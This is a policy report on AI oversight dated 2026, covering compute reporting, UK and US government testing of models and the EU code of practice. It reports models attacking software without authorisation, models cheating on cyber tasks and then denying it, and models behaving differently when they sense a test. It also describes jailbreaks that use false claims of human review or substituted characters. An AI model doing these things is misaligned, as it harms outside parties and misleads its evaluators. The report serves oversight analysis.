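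Without access to a customer's code and data, a provider can't currently verify what kind of data went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing", which protects data even while a machine is processing it, will eventually let customers prove such things without revealing secrets. They also acknowledge that developers may try to disguise their work. For example, a developer could split a project between two providers so that neither saw a run above the threshold. A regulator would catch this only by combining the two providers' records.

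The United States began to move in this direction under Biden. The quarterly rule would have made cloud companies report their own large clusters, but not each customer's training runs. A separate draft rule would have required American cloud companies to tell the government when foreign customers trained powerful models, according to the trade publication Mobile World Live. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend such record keeping to American customers. Under the two proposals, a cloud company would have reported a foreign developer's training run but not an identical run by an American developer. The government would have relied on the American developer to report its own run.

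Keeping records would probably have a small direct cost, since providers collect most of the data for billing and only a few customers train models at this scale. The Commerce Department's estimate implies that each developer would spend about 333 hours a year on its reports. If a provider spent the same amount of time, it would cost around $67,000 at the same assumed wage, or about 0.1% of the $50 million bill. Verifying customers' claims would cost more, because providers would have to develop reliable ways to distinguish types of work and update them as customers changed their methods. Cutting off a customer could cost a provider the whole $50 million.

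The indirect costs are harder to estimate. Customers pay cloud companies partly for confidentiality, and foreign governments may not want to rent computers from a company that reports to the US government. Heim and colleagues warn that oversight could make it harder for American providers to sell abroad, and that developers could move their work to countries with looser rules unless many governments adopted the scheme together.

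The proposal would also add the least where developers own their computers. Google and Meta train models in their own data centres, and Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to them so that no company could avoid those duties by calling its compute internal. But Google's cloud business would then be reporting on Google's own AI models. Even a separate provider may have a financial interest in the developer's success, as Amazon and Google both supply compute to Anthropic and have invested in it. Reports from providers would be most useful when developers rent their chips from companies that have no such interest.

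## Government testing of models before release

Governments have to test a model to learn what it can do, because a compute report shows how much computation went into the model but very little about its abilities. Britain set up what is now the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of its science and technology department, in 2023. CAISI, which the Trump administration renamed CAISSI in 2026, does similar work for the American government. Both rely on developers to hand over unreleased models voluntarily, and neither can stop a release.

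### One test from start to finish

On 1 December 2026 UK AISI published the results of a hacking test on three OpenAI models. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to find out whether a model working alone could break through a well-designed company network with no planted weaknesses.

The institute had access to the models through a voluntary arrangement. OpenAI said the testers used a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. They also tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

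The testers ran all three models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so that refusals wouldn't hide the models' skill. Ordinary customers can't switch these safeguards off, so this kind of test needs the developer's help.

The network, called Zero Energy, belonged to a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes three separately managed parts, for corporate work, administration and research, with encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on the machines. The American security company SpecterOps helped build the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. Each model started on a computer attached to the network, without a login. It had to gain administrative control of the research part, and the testers gave it no hints.

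| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. Some news stories led with a time of 5 hours and 18 minutes for GPT-6.2 Astra, but that run was unusually quick, at about a third of the median time. Twelve successes out of twelve is also less conclusive than it looks, because a model that succeeded only 78% of the time would produce that result about once in every 20 sets of twelve runs.

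AISI's summary doesn't give the number of days it had each model, but the run times suggest roughly how many it needed. At the median speed, 12 runs of GPT-6 Astra would take about three weeks one after another, and 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra nearly eight days. A tester with less time has to run several copies at once or do fewer runs. Computing for the 23 successes cost only about $6,700, if each cost the median amount. The larger expense was the labor of building the network, which took five months. Its builders had expected to use it for several more months, but a model solved it the first time they ran the test.

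A badly configured router let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. The test therefore measured what they could do once inside the network, not whether they could have got in. The network also had no human defenders, and the testers had turned off one of Windows' stronger protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. Zero Energy also lacked cloud services, which real companies mostly use.

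*OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*, in The Straits Times, reported that the institute nevertheless called the results "a floor, not a ceiling". Better tools, a larger budget or a human helper could make the models more effective. The description is fair for the models' skill, but the success rate is not a minimum for attacks on real companies, where someone may be watching the network. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but warned that it did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

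The institute gave its findings to the Prime Minister before his speech on 30 November, and the National Cyber Security Centre used them to urge British organisations to reassess their risks. OpenAI alone made the decision to release GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out about two weeks before the results. The company responded to the findings that the public version had stricter protections against high-risk cyber requests, and that customers who wanted broader access had to pass an additional security review. It is unclear how much the British test influenced those protections.

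### How access spread after Bletchley

The companies that backed government testing at Bletchley Park in November 2023 didn't specify how many models they would submit, how early, or with what kind of access, so it was hard to say afterwards whether anyone had broken the agreement.

Accounts of the first few months differ. In an early progress report, AISI wrote that it had tested a frontier model before its deployment and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies. But Politico reported in April 2024 that OpenAI and Meta had not given AISI early access to their next models. Both accounts could be true, since one cooperative developer would have been enough for AISI's claim. Outsiders couldn't check because AISI declined to name the models it had tested, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. In May, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British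 research body, questioned the voluntary approach.

MLex's *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* suggests that the programme soon became substantial, but it is unclear from the total how many of the tests took place before release.

The American institute's 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic covered joint safety assessments and research on reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. NIST announced that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, by the time Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026.

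The five companies have agreed to different things. Rozen and Godoy reported in *Factbox-What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft* that Anthropic had given CAISI both released and unreleased models, with detailed documents on known weaknesses and on how its safeguards worked. Google DeepMind promised access to its "proprietary models" and data. Microsoft spoke of building shared datasets and procedures for testing, but did not specify which models it would provide. xAI didn't immediately respond to their questions. A tester with Anthropic's documents can start from weaknesses the company already knows about, instead of first spending time finding them with only the model.

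The table shows the agreements and tests that were publicly known in late 2026.

| Developer | Agreement with the American centre | Testing by UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Since August 2024 | Early access to GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Anthropic | Since August 2024 | Long-standing arrangement, but no early access to Mythos 5.1 |
| Google DeepMind | Since May 2026 | Tests of Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026 |
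| Microsoft | Since May 2026 | Agreement announced in 2026 |
| xAI | Since May 2026 | None known |
| Meta, Mistral | None known | None known |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai | None known | None known |

Four of the nine developers that the Future of Life Institute graded in July 2026 (44%) have an agreement with the American centre. All four are American, and Meta is the only one of the five American companies in the group without an agreement, which puts the American share at 80%. Microsoft was not in the group. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reports that Meta and Nvidia attended a White House meeting on model testing in August, but attending doesn't commit a company to submit anything.

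CAISI has tested Chinese models without an agreement. In a letter on the centre's research, *CAISI Letter* (2026), the American senator Ted Budd cites its evaluation of DeepSeek, which found "shortcomings and risks". DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so a foreign government can examine them without permission. But the government has to wait until DeepSeek releases them, and nobody can recall the copies that others have already downloaded.

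### The American framework for hacking tests

The May agreements were a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) noted. In April, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities. More than 60 of the president's allies, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, then urged him to have the government vet models before release. But Axios' *Scoop* (2026) found that even officials who supported testing had backed away from the idea that the government should approve models.

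The administration had been considering an order for a voluntary review of up to 90 days, according to *White House delay on AI testing order raises regulatory risk* from Traders Union, an investment site and not a strong source. The administration postponed that order. In response to the order that President Trump signed on 2 June, Skadden advised companies to plan for a review of up to 30 days.

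Officials completed the resulting framework by its August deadline. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary tests of whether advanced American models can carry out cyberattacks. The White House has shared the details with only a few companies, and Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported industry concern that the others might not volunteer because they wouldn't know enough about what they were agreeing to.

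There is a reasonable case for keeping parts of such a framework secret. If developers knew the exact tasks, they could train a model to do badly on them, and attackers could learn which abilities officials fear most. *US spares Chinese AI models from safety testing framework*, a summary on a news aggregator, reports that the thresholds are classified. But the government could publish the list of participating companies, the length of access and the procedure for handling a bad result without revealing any test questions. Since it hasn't promised to do so, outsiders can't calculate the framework's uptake.

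The government has also restricted models outside the testing agreements. In June it imposed export restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect cut off foreign users for a time. That month it also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners, according to GMX's *White House tells OpenAI to limit release of newest model*. CAISI has no veto, but the government it belongs to can make a release very difficult, so a developer deciding whether to submit a model has to consider who else will see the result.

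### The dispute over British access

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations on 1 September 2026, without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. British officials feared that American companies were becoming more protectionist. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

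Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until American testers had examined them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* repeats a senior official's explanation that the developers were American companies and that the same policy had applied to every new frontier model. The official said the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. ITPro reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that neither company responded to its request for confirmation.

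The request was about who tests first, and UK AISI did test GPT-6 Astra before its release. But a tester that goes second can lose most of its time. Suppose a developer will wait 35 days and the Americans use 30. The British then have five days, enough for only two typical runs of GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy unless they run several copies at once. If the developer won't wait beyond the American review, the British test comes after release.

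In October the White House dropped its objection, according to Telegraph reports cited in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, The Indian Express). Britain has no major developer of its own, so its access depends on foreign companies and, as that autumn showed, on the government of the United States, where most of them are based.

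### Budgets and independence

The American centre has better access than its British counterpart, UK AISI, but far less money. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation published by ABC News in November 2026, put the American centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's. That implies a British budget of about $80 million. UK AISI had roughly 100 employees in May, some of them from the intelligence agencies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

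The American centre has also lacked steady leadership. In April the administration hired a director and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been filling in since. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, although the centre belongs to the Commerce Department. The White House didn't answer specific questions about this.

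Critics worry that political appointees could soften or suppress a finding that embarrasses the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, since officials may take more notice of a tester that also has less freedom to publish. For people outside the government, the loss of publication is the more serious problem, because they can't tell whether anyone has altered a report they never see.

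Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* recommends establishing CAISI in law so that a hostile administration couldn't easily abolish it. The proposed AI Security and Innovation Act would do this and add a little money, but it would leave the centre's work and powers much as they are.

UK AISI has more staff and publishes more, but it isn't fully independent either. It depends on developers' goodwill for its main source of information, and it might lose access to the next model if it writes a harsh report. There is little sign so far that this risk has deterred it from reporting bad results. In September it published evidence that GPT-6 Astra, in a simulation with its safeguards off, had completed unauthorised attacks on other people's software in 29.2% of runs. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks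 despite being told not to* (2026). OpenAI still gave the institute early access to GPT-6.2 Astra.

### What developers give up and what they gain

Delay is potentially the largest cost of testing. If a developer expects a new model to bring in $1 billion in its first year, holding it back for 30 days postpones about $82 million of revenue, and a 90-day review would postpone about $247 million. The developer could also lose customers to a rival that launches first. These costs apply only if the model is otherwise ready for release. A company that is still fixing its own safeguards can let government testers work during the same weeks without delaying the release.

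Handing over a model also creates security risks. A version with its safeguards removed would be valuable to criminals and foreign spies, and the developer's documents could help a rival. The American agreements allow testing in classified environments. Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that CAISI also began working with the nonprofit OpenMined in March 2026 on ways to evaluate systems while keeping data confidential.

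Testing can put outsiders at risk. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had acted against real people and organisations during UK AISI's tests. The institute ran Zero Energy without internet access, which protects outsiders but prevents the models from using online information as a real attacker would.

The staff time needed for government testing is probably a minor burden for a large developer compared with an unwelcome finding. Someone has to prepare a special version of the model, write the documents and answer questions, but a large developer already has people who do this for its internal tests. An unwelcome finding may require weeks of repairs, lead to bad press or, in the United States, reach officials who have recently restricted other models.

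In return, developers get expert help at little or no charge. Few could easily match a team with access to intelligence about real attackers, and government testers may find a flaw before a criminal does. An outside test can also reassure customers. Natasha Crampton, who is responsible for Microsoft's AI safeguards, said when her company signed that rigorous testing was "essential to building trust and confidence", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*.

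Companies may also gain influence. CAISI is the industry's main contact in the American government for testing and developing good practice, so companies that work with it may be able to shape later standards. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which suggests it considers the relationship worthwhile. A less flattering explanation is that it might prefer a friendly tester with no veto over releases to a regulator with one. The request is consistent with either motive or both.

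### Changes to released models

The best evidence that testing improves models comes from cases involving specific flaws. CAISI's testers found that they could get past Anthropic's safeguards by falsely claiming that a human had reviewed a request, or by substituting characters in the text. Anthropic said it had fixed these weaknesses. OpenAI worked with CAISI on a flaw in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. The flaw could have let an attacker take control of the computer during a session and impersonate the user on any website the user was logged in to. Both accounts come from the companies, which have an incentive to describe the cooperation as useful, but the accounts are specific enough to be credible.

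Broader evidence of progress comes from Britain. Specialists at UK AISI measure how long they take to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting around a model's safety rules. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from the British science department (DSIT), states that this time rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours.

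Government testers deserve only part of the credit for this improvement. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes ongoing work with Anthropic and OpenAI to find and fix weaknesses, but developers also improved their safeguards for their own reasons. Anthropic, for instance, built its classifiers to meet its own safety framework. Nobody has compared similar models with and without government testing, so the testers' share of the credit is unknown. Despite the improvement, testers could still get around the safeguards of every system they examined.

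All these changes are repairs. In none of these cases did a developer withhold a model because of what a government tester had found.

### Testing without the power to block

Patients can infer that a drug sold in pharmacies passed a regulator's review, but the public can't infer from an AI model's release that it passed government testing. Suppose testers find no serious danger in one model, a flaw in a second that its developer fixes, and a flaw in a third that its developer chooses not to fix. The developers can release all three models and truthfully advertise that the government tested them. If the testers publish nothing, the public can't tell the three models apart.

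Publishing test results can partly substitute for a power to block a model's release, because customers, journalists and legislators can put pressure on a company that ignores a bad result. The British institute publishes some results, although it said in 2024 that they were a snapshot and did not certify a model as safe or unsafe. The American centre now publishes almost none. The Zero Energy results appeared only after GPT-6.2 Astra was on sale, too late to influence customers' or legislators' views of whether OpenAI should release it.

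Developers can also choose which models to submit. The British institute's record covers the models it received, which did not include Mythos 5.1. If companies tend to hold back their most sensitive models, the published results will make the industry look safer than it is.

Even with full access and prompt publication, a test can mislead. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models UK AISI checked had cheated on cyber tasks, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. A model that reaches the right answer by a forbidden shortcut may get a score that overstates its hacking skill. Models may also behave differently when they notice signs of a simulation, which the institute considered the main limitation of its September results. It could therefore say only that GPT-6 Astra might attempt the same attacks in the real world.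 Zero Energy can't show whether the safeguards on the released version would stop an attacker.

These weaknesses are also a reason not to give testers a veto too soon. An official who had to approve or reject GPT-6.2 Astra based on Zero Energy would have had to decide how much the router error mattered, and how far results from a network without human defenders apply to one that has them. A veto would probably also make developers more guarded. Anthropic would have had less reason to give CAISI a list of known weaknesses if the centre could have used it to block a release. But the American government has already shown that it will restrict models by other means, so developers may become more guarded even though testers still cannot block a release.

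## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

British and American officials can test a model before its release only if the developer agrees. In the EU, the AI Act requires every company that places a general-purpose model on the market to document it, and developers of the most advanced models must also test them and reduce serious risks. Companies can choose to follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they fulfil these duties, which also bind companies that refuse to sign it.

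Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, which took a year. According to the European Commission, more than 1,400 participants contributed, from industry, universities, campaign groups, copyright holders and EU governments.

### The three chapters

The transparency chapter includes a standard form on which a company documents its model for regulators and for businesses that build products on it. The chapter is meant for all providers of general-purpose models. According to interface, a European think tank, providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt unless the model poses a systemic risk.

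The copyright chapter applies to all providers, including open-source ones. The AI Act requires each provider to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting copyright owners' decisions to opt out of data mining. The chapter offers practical ways to meet this requirement.

The safety and security chapter is for the few companies whose models pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the four legal duties behind it: evaluating models, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and protecting models against digital and physical attack. The Act states these duties in a few lines, and *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) expands them into ten detailed commitments.

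A company can sign only some chapters, but it then has to prove compliance for the rest by other means.

### What a signatory gains

A signatory knows in advance that the Commission will compare its conduct with the code. If it hires an outside evaluator, it can point to the relevant passage, while a non-signatory that does the same has to argue that its arrangement is good enough.

The Commission promises that signatories may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, but a signatory could still lose a dispute about whether it has complied. CSET calls this benefit a "presumption of conformity", which probably overstates it, because the Act reserves that presumption for companies that follow formal European technical standards.

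The most valuable benefit of signing may have been the AI Office's promise that, until August 2026, it would not accuse signatories of breaking the code or the Act if they had not yet fully implemented the code. The European Commission gave cybersecurity measures as an example of work that takes time. The promise has expired, so a company that signs now gains less than one that signed in 2025.

Signatories also belong to a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code. Microsoft may have valued such contact. In July 2025 its president, Brad Smith, said the company would probably sign and welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with industry, according to a Reuters report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The Act also requires the Commission to take commitments made under a code into account when it fines a company.

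A disadvantage of signing is that officials can spot a breach of a specific promise more easily than a breach of the Act's general wording.

### What was new in the safety chapter

Most of the large signatories already did part of what the chapter requires. The table compares its main requirements with their practice before July 2025.

| Demand | What large developers already did | What was new |
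|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Most had safety frameworks and tested for biological and cyber dangers | Criteria for acceptable risk, and a report to the AI Office before release |
| Outside evaluation | Some, including OpenAI and Anthropic, let outsiders test certain models early | Outside evaluation as the rule, with deep technical access |
| Incident reporting | They disclosed incidents when they chose to | Reports to the authorities by fixed deadlines |
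| Security | Most frameworks covered the protection of model weights | A stated goal that names the attackers the protection should stop |
| Internal responsibility | Few described an internal audit of risk | Four defined roles, including one for independent assurance |

A signatory has to identify the systemic risks of its model, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable under criteria it set beforehand, and reduce them if they are not. This goes well beyond most existing frameworks, since all twelve that SaferAI graded scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept. The chapter also covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI removed in April 2025 from the dangers its own framework tracks.

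The company then puts its reasoning into a model report, which, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, covers the model's behaviour, the risks, the company's safeguards and any outside evaluations. Large developers already published similar documents for many models. Under the code, a regulator receives the report before release and can compare it with what the company later tells the public. But the company doesn't need the regulator's approval to release the model.

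Much of this material is confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell which signatories have complied. Mistral signed the whole code, but the Future of Life Institute found in mid-2026 that the company had not published a full safety framework. Signatories have to give their frameworks to the AI Office but don't always have to publish them, so Mistral may have one that only officials have seen.

The rule on outside evaluation is probably the largest change. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), qualified independent evaluators must assess each model for systemic risk unless the company has already shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one, or has made reasonable efforts to find evaluators and failed. The company must give evaluators adequate access, which can include the model's written reasoning, the internal numbers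 it computes while running, and the version with the fewest safeguards. By the end of 2024, only half of the White House signatories had shown any external red-teaming, and few outside testers had access this deep.

AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* presents the rule as an answer to the worry that companies are "grading their own homework". How well it addresses that worry depends on the exceptions. Few organisations can test a frontier model well, so a developer could plausibly claim that it looked for an evaluator and found none available before launch.

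According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the code requires signatories to report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, send updates every four weeks after that, and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A developer that discovers a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of its model's weights, has five days to submit the first report. Signatories must also look for incidents in news reports, research papers and incident databases.

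### Who signed and who refused

In September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies as signatories to the whole code. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI and Cohere. The other 13 are ServiceNow, WRITER, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Pleias, Domyn, Dweve, Almawave, AI Studio Delta and Open Hippo. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. The first list, in August 2025, had 26 names. Several small organisations have since dropped off and a few companies have joined, but all the large developers that signed at the start remain.

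The Future of Life Institute graded nine AI developers in July 2026. Four of them (44%) have signed the whole code, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter, so five (56%) have accepted that chapter. Meta and the three Chinese developers have not signed any part of the code.

Eight days after the code came out, Meta announced that it would not sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). He objected that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He added that Meta shared other businesses' concerns that this overreach would hold back AI in Europe.

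The complaint about scope has some substance. The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, but it doesn't clearly require outside evaluators, whereas the code does, with exceptions. According to ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act*, the Commission replies that the code is only one way to meet the Act's obligations and that companies may choose another. This is legally correct. But if Meta compares its measures with the code's, as the Commission suggests, it may have to explain to officials why it does less than the code describes, even though it never agreed to follow the code.

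The complaint about uncertainty also has some support. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is devoted to interpreting one of the ten commitments, which concerns who inside a company is responsible for risk. It came out in October 2026, more than a year after the duties began and nearly three months after fines became possible. The report focuses on the measure that requires companies to assign the four roles, because it finds that measure most in need of clarification, and provides a detailed checklist.

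xAI gave different reasons. It announced in July 2025 that it supported AI safety and would sign that chapter, but it considered other parts of the code harmful to innovation and the copyright provisions an overreach. xAI thus accepted the longest and probably most expensive chapter while refusing the two shorter ones. For xAI, at least, the work involved was apparently not the main obstacle. A company that faces or expects copyright lawsuits may see more danger in promises about training data than in promises to test its models.

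No major Chinese developer is on the list of signatories, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai, MiniMax, 01.AI and Moonshot AI. Their absence is harder to interpret than Meta's refusal. A developer may object to the code, comply in another way, or believe it has no duties because it doesn't offer its latest model in the EU. Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI had signed the Seoul commitments, so they don't oppose every safety pledge, but no regulator could fine them for breaking those commitments.

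### Estimates of the cost

The main published estimate of compliance costs predates both the code and the final text of the Act. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) calculated the cost of complying with a stricter draft that the European Parliament had proposed. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, wanted tougher rules and used the estimate to argue for them.

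It estimated that compliance would cost between 0.07% and 1.34% of the total investment in a model. For internal evaluation, it assumed five extra employees working for three months at San Francisco salaries, or longer for larger models. It added the costs of an outside evaluation, technical documentation and a quality management system. For a model at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the total is about €980,000, or 0.42% of a €234 million investment. The percentage falls as models grow, because documentation costs the same for any model and evaluation costs rise much more slowly than spending on chips.

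The estimate counts only work beyond what the companies already did, which is the right way to measure change from existing practice. But the €138,000 it includes for outside evaluation of such a model looks low today. UK AISI's Zero Energy network alone took five months to build. The estimate also leaves out the cost of protecting weights against skilled thieves, the risk of exposing secrets to evaluators, and any launch delay. If a model would earn $1 billion in its first year, a 30-day delay would postpone roughly 80 times as much revenue as the total estimated cost. The code doesn't require a waiting period, but a developer that starts its outside evaluation late could delay its own launch.

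A large developer could probably afford the paperwork and staff even if they cost several times the estimate. But the estimate barely addresses the costs that companies such as Meta are likely to care about most, and Kaplan didn't quantify them either.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on developers took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not punish breaches until 2 August 2026. It can now request technical documents, evaluate models itself, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that the Commission can evaluate models before release and restrict access to the European market.

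The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher limit for companies with turnover above €500 million, which include the large developers. Business Today reports that proportionate caps apply to small companies and start-ups. For a large developer, losing access to the European market could cost more than the fine.

The Commission has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as lead scientific adviser to its AI Office. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the office. These measures give the office some ability to check what companies report.

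The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that they went to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The questions covered training data and copyright, and some asked developers of advanced models about safety, security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. According to Mondaq, the office can carry out its own evaluation if the answers are insufficient, and a company risks a fine for giving incorrect or misleading ones.

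Chinese companies were among the recipients of the Commission's requests, and the Commission was still reviewing the replies in October, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission has not named the companies, so outsiders can't test its suggestion that non-signatories would receive more requests than signatories. It does not appear to have fined any model developer by early December.

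Five weeks after enforcement began, Meta and the Chinese companies were still not on the list of signatories, and xAI had not signed the other two chapters. Whether companies changed their conduct is harder to judge. Foo (2026) reported on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their models' hacking incidents before the public learned of them. The companies could not yet be fined, but the legal duty already existed and fines would become possible within days. In November, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response.

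OpenAI and Anthropic both signed every chapter of the code but have dealt with the regulator differently. In May 2026, a Commission spokesman said that OpenAI had proactively offered access, while talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage, according to KFGO.

In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three campaign groups, including The Future Society, have asked EU leaders to enforce the Act fully, with market bans and fines if necessary. They argue that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about compute and test results. Campaigners have an interest in stricter enforcement, but the problem is real because a regulator that only reads model reports could miss a badly designed test.

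Smaller developers have shown little visible reaction to the AI Act. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) searched the public pages on Hugging Face in September 2026. Of more than 4.2 million pages describing models, datasets and applications, only 1,394 (0.033%) contained a relevant mention of the Act, and most of those only claimed compliance or passed responsibility to someone else. One developer, by contrast, said it had retired two old versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion partly to prepare for the Act. Many of these projects have no duties under the Act, and a company can comply without mentioning it, so the low count is almost no evidence of how OpenAI or Google have responded.

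### The separate code on labelling

A second EU code, on the transparency of AI-generated content, has far more signatories than the general-purpose code. It supports a different part of the Act, which since 2 August 2026 has required chatbots to be identified as AI, deepfakes to be labelled, and generated content to carry marks that software can detect. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to add those marks. As with the general-purpose code, the legal duties apply whether or not a company signs.

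The European Commission's first list had more than 180 signatories. By 18 November the Commission counted 266, about 40% more than at the end of July. That is nearly 13 times as many as the general-purpose code has, but the two totals cover very different groups.

The general-purpose code is for companies that develop models. The labelling code has one section for providers of systems that generate content, with 103 signatories, and another for organisations that use such systems, with 219. Fifty-six organisations signed both. Signatories of the second section include the airline Lufthansa, the jeweller Bulgari, the National Bank of Romania and several Greek news sites, and 14 are local offices of two networks, McCann and Universal Media. According to the European Commission, makers of marking and detection tools may also sign the first section. These companies stand to gain customers if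 marking and detection become more common.

A fairer comparison looks at the same companies under both codes. The table uses the nine developers that the Future of Life Institute graded.

| Developer | General-purpose code | Labelling code |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral, OpenAI | Whole code | Signed |
| Meta | Not signed | Signed |
| xAI | Safety and security chapter only | Not signed |
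| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai | Not signed | Not signed |

Five of the nine have signed the labelling code and four have signed the whole general-purpose code, so the large gap between the two codes' signatory totals almost disappears in this group. Amazon and IBM signed the general-purpose code but are not on the labelling list.

Meta's signature on the labelling code also narrows the possible explanations for its earlier refusal to sign the general-purpose AI code. Both codes are voluntary, and breaking the law behind either can bring a fine of up to 3% of turnover, so Meta evidently doesn't reject every code that the Commission might enforce. The labelling code was much closer to what Meta already did, since Meta helps to steer the industry body that develops a labelling standard.

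## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have written into law much of what AI companies promised in Seoul: California in September 2025, New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. A year before signing California's law, the governor had vetoed a much stricter bill aimed at nearly the same developers. Companies' reactions to the two bills therefore offer a rough test of how a bill's strictness affects whether they accept it.

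### SB 1047 and SB 53

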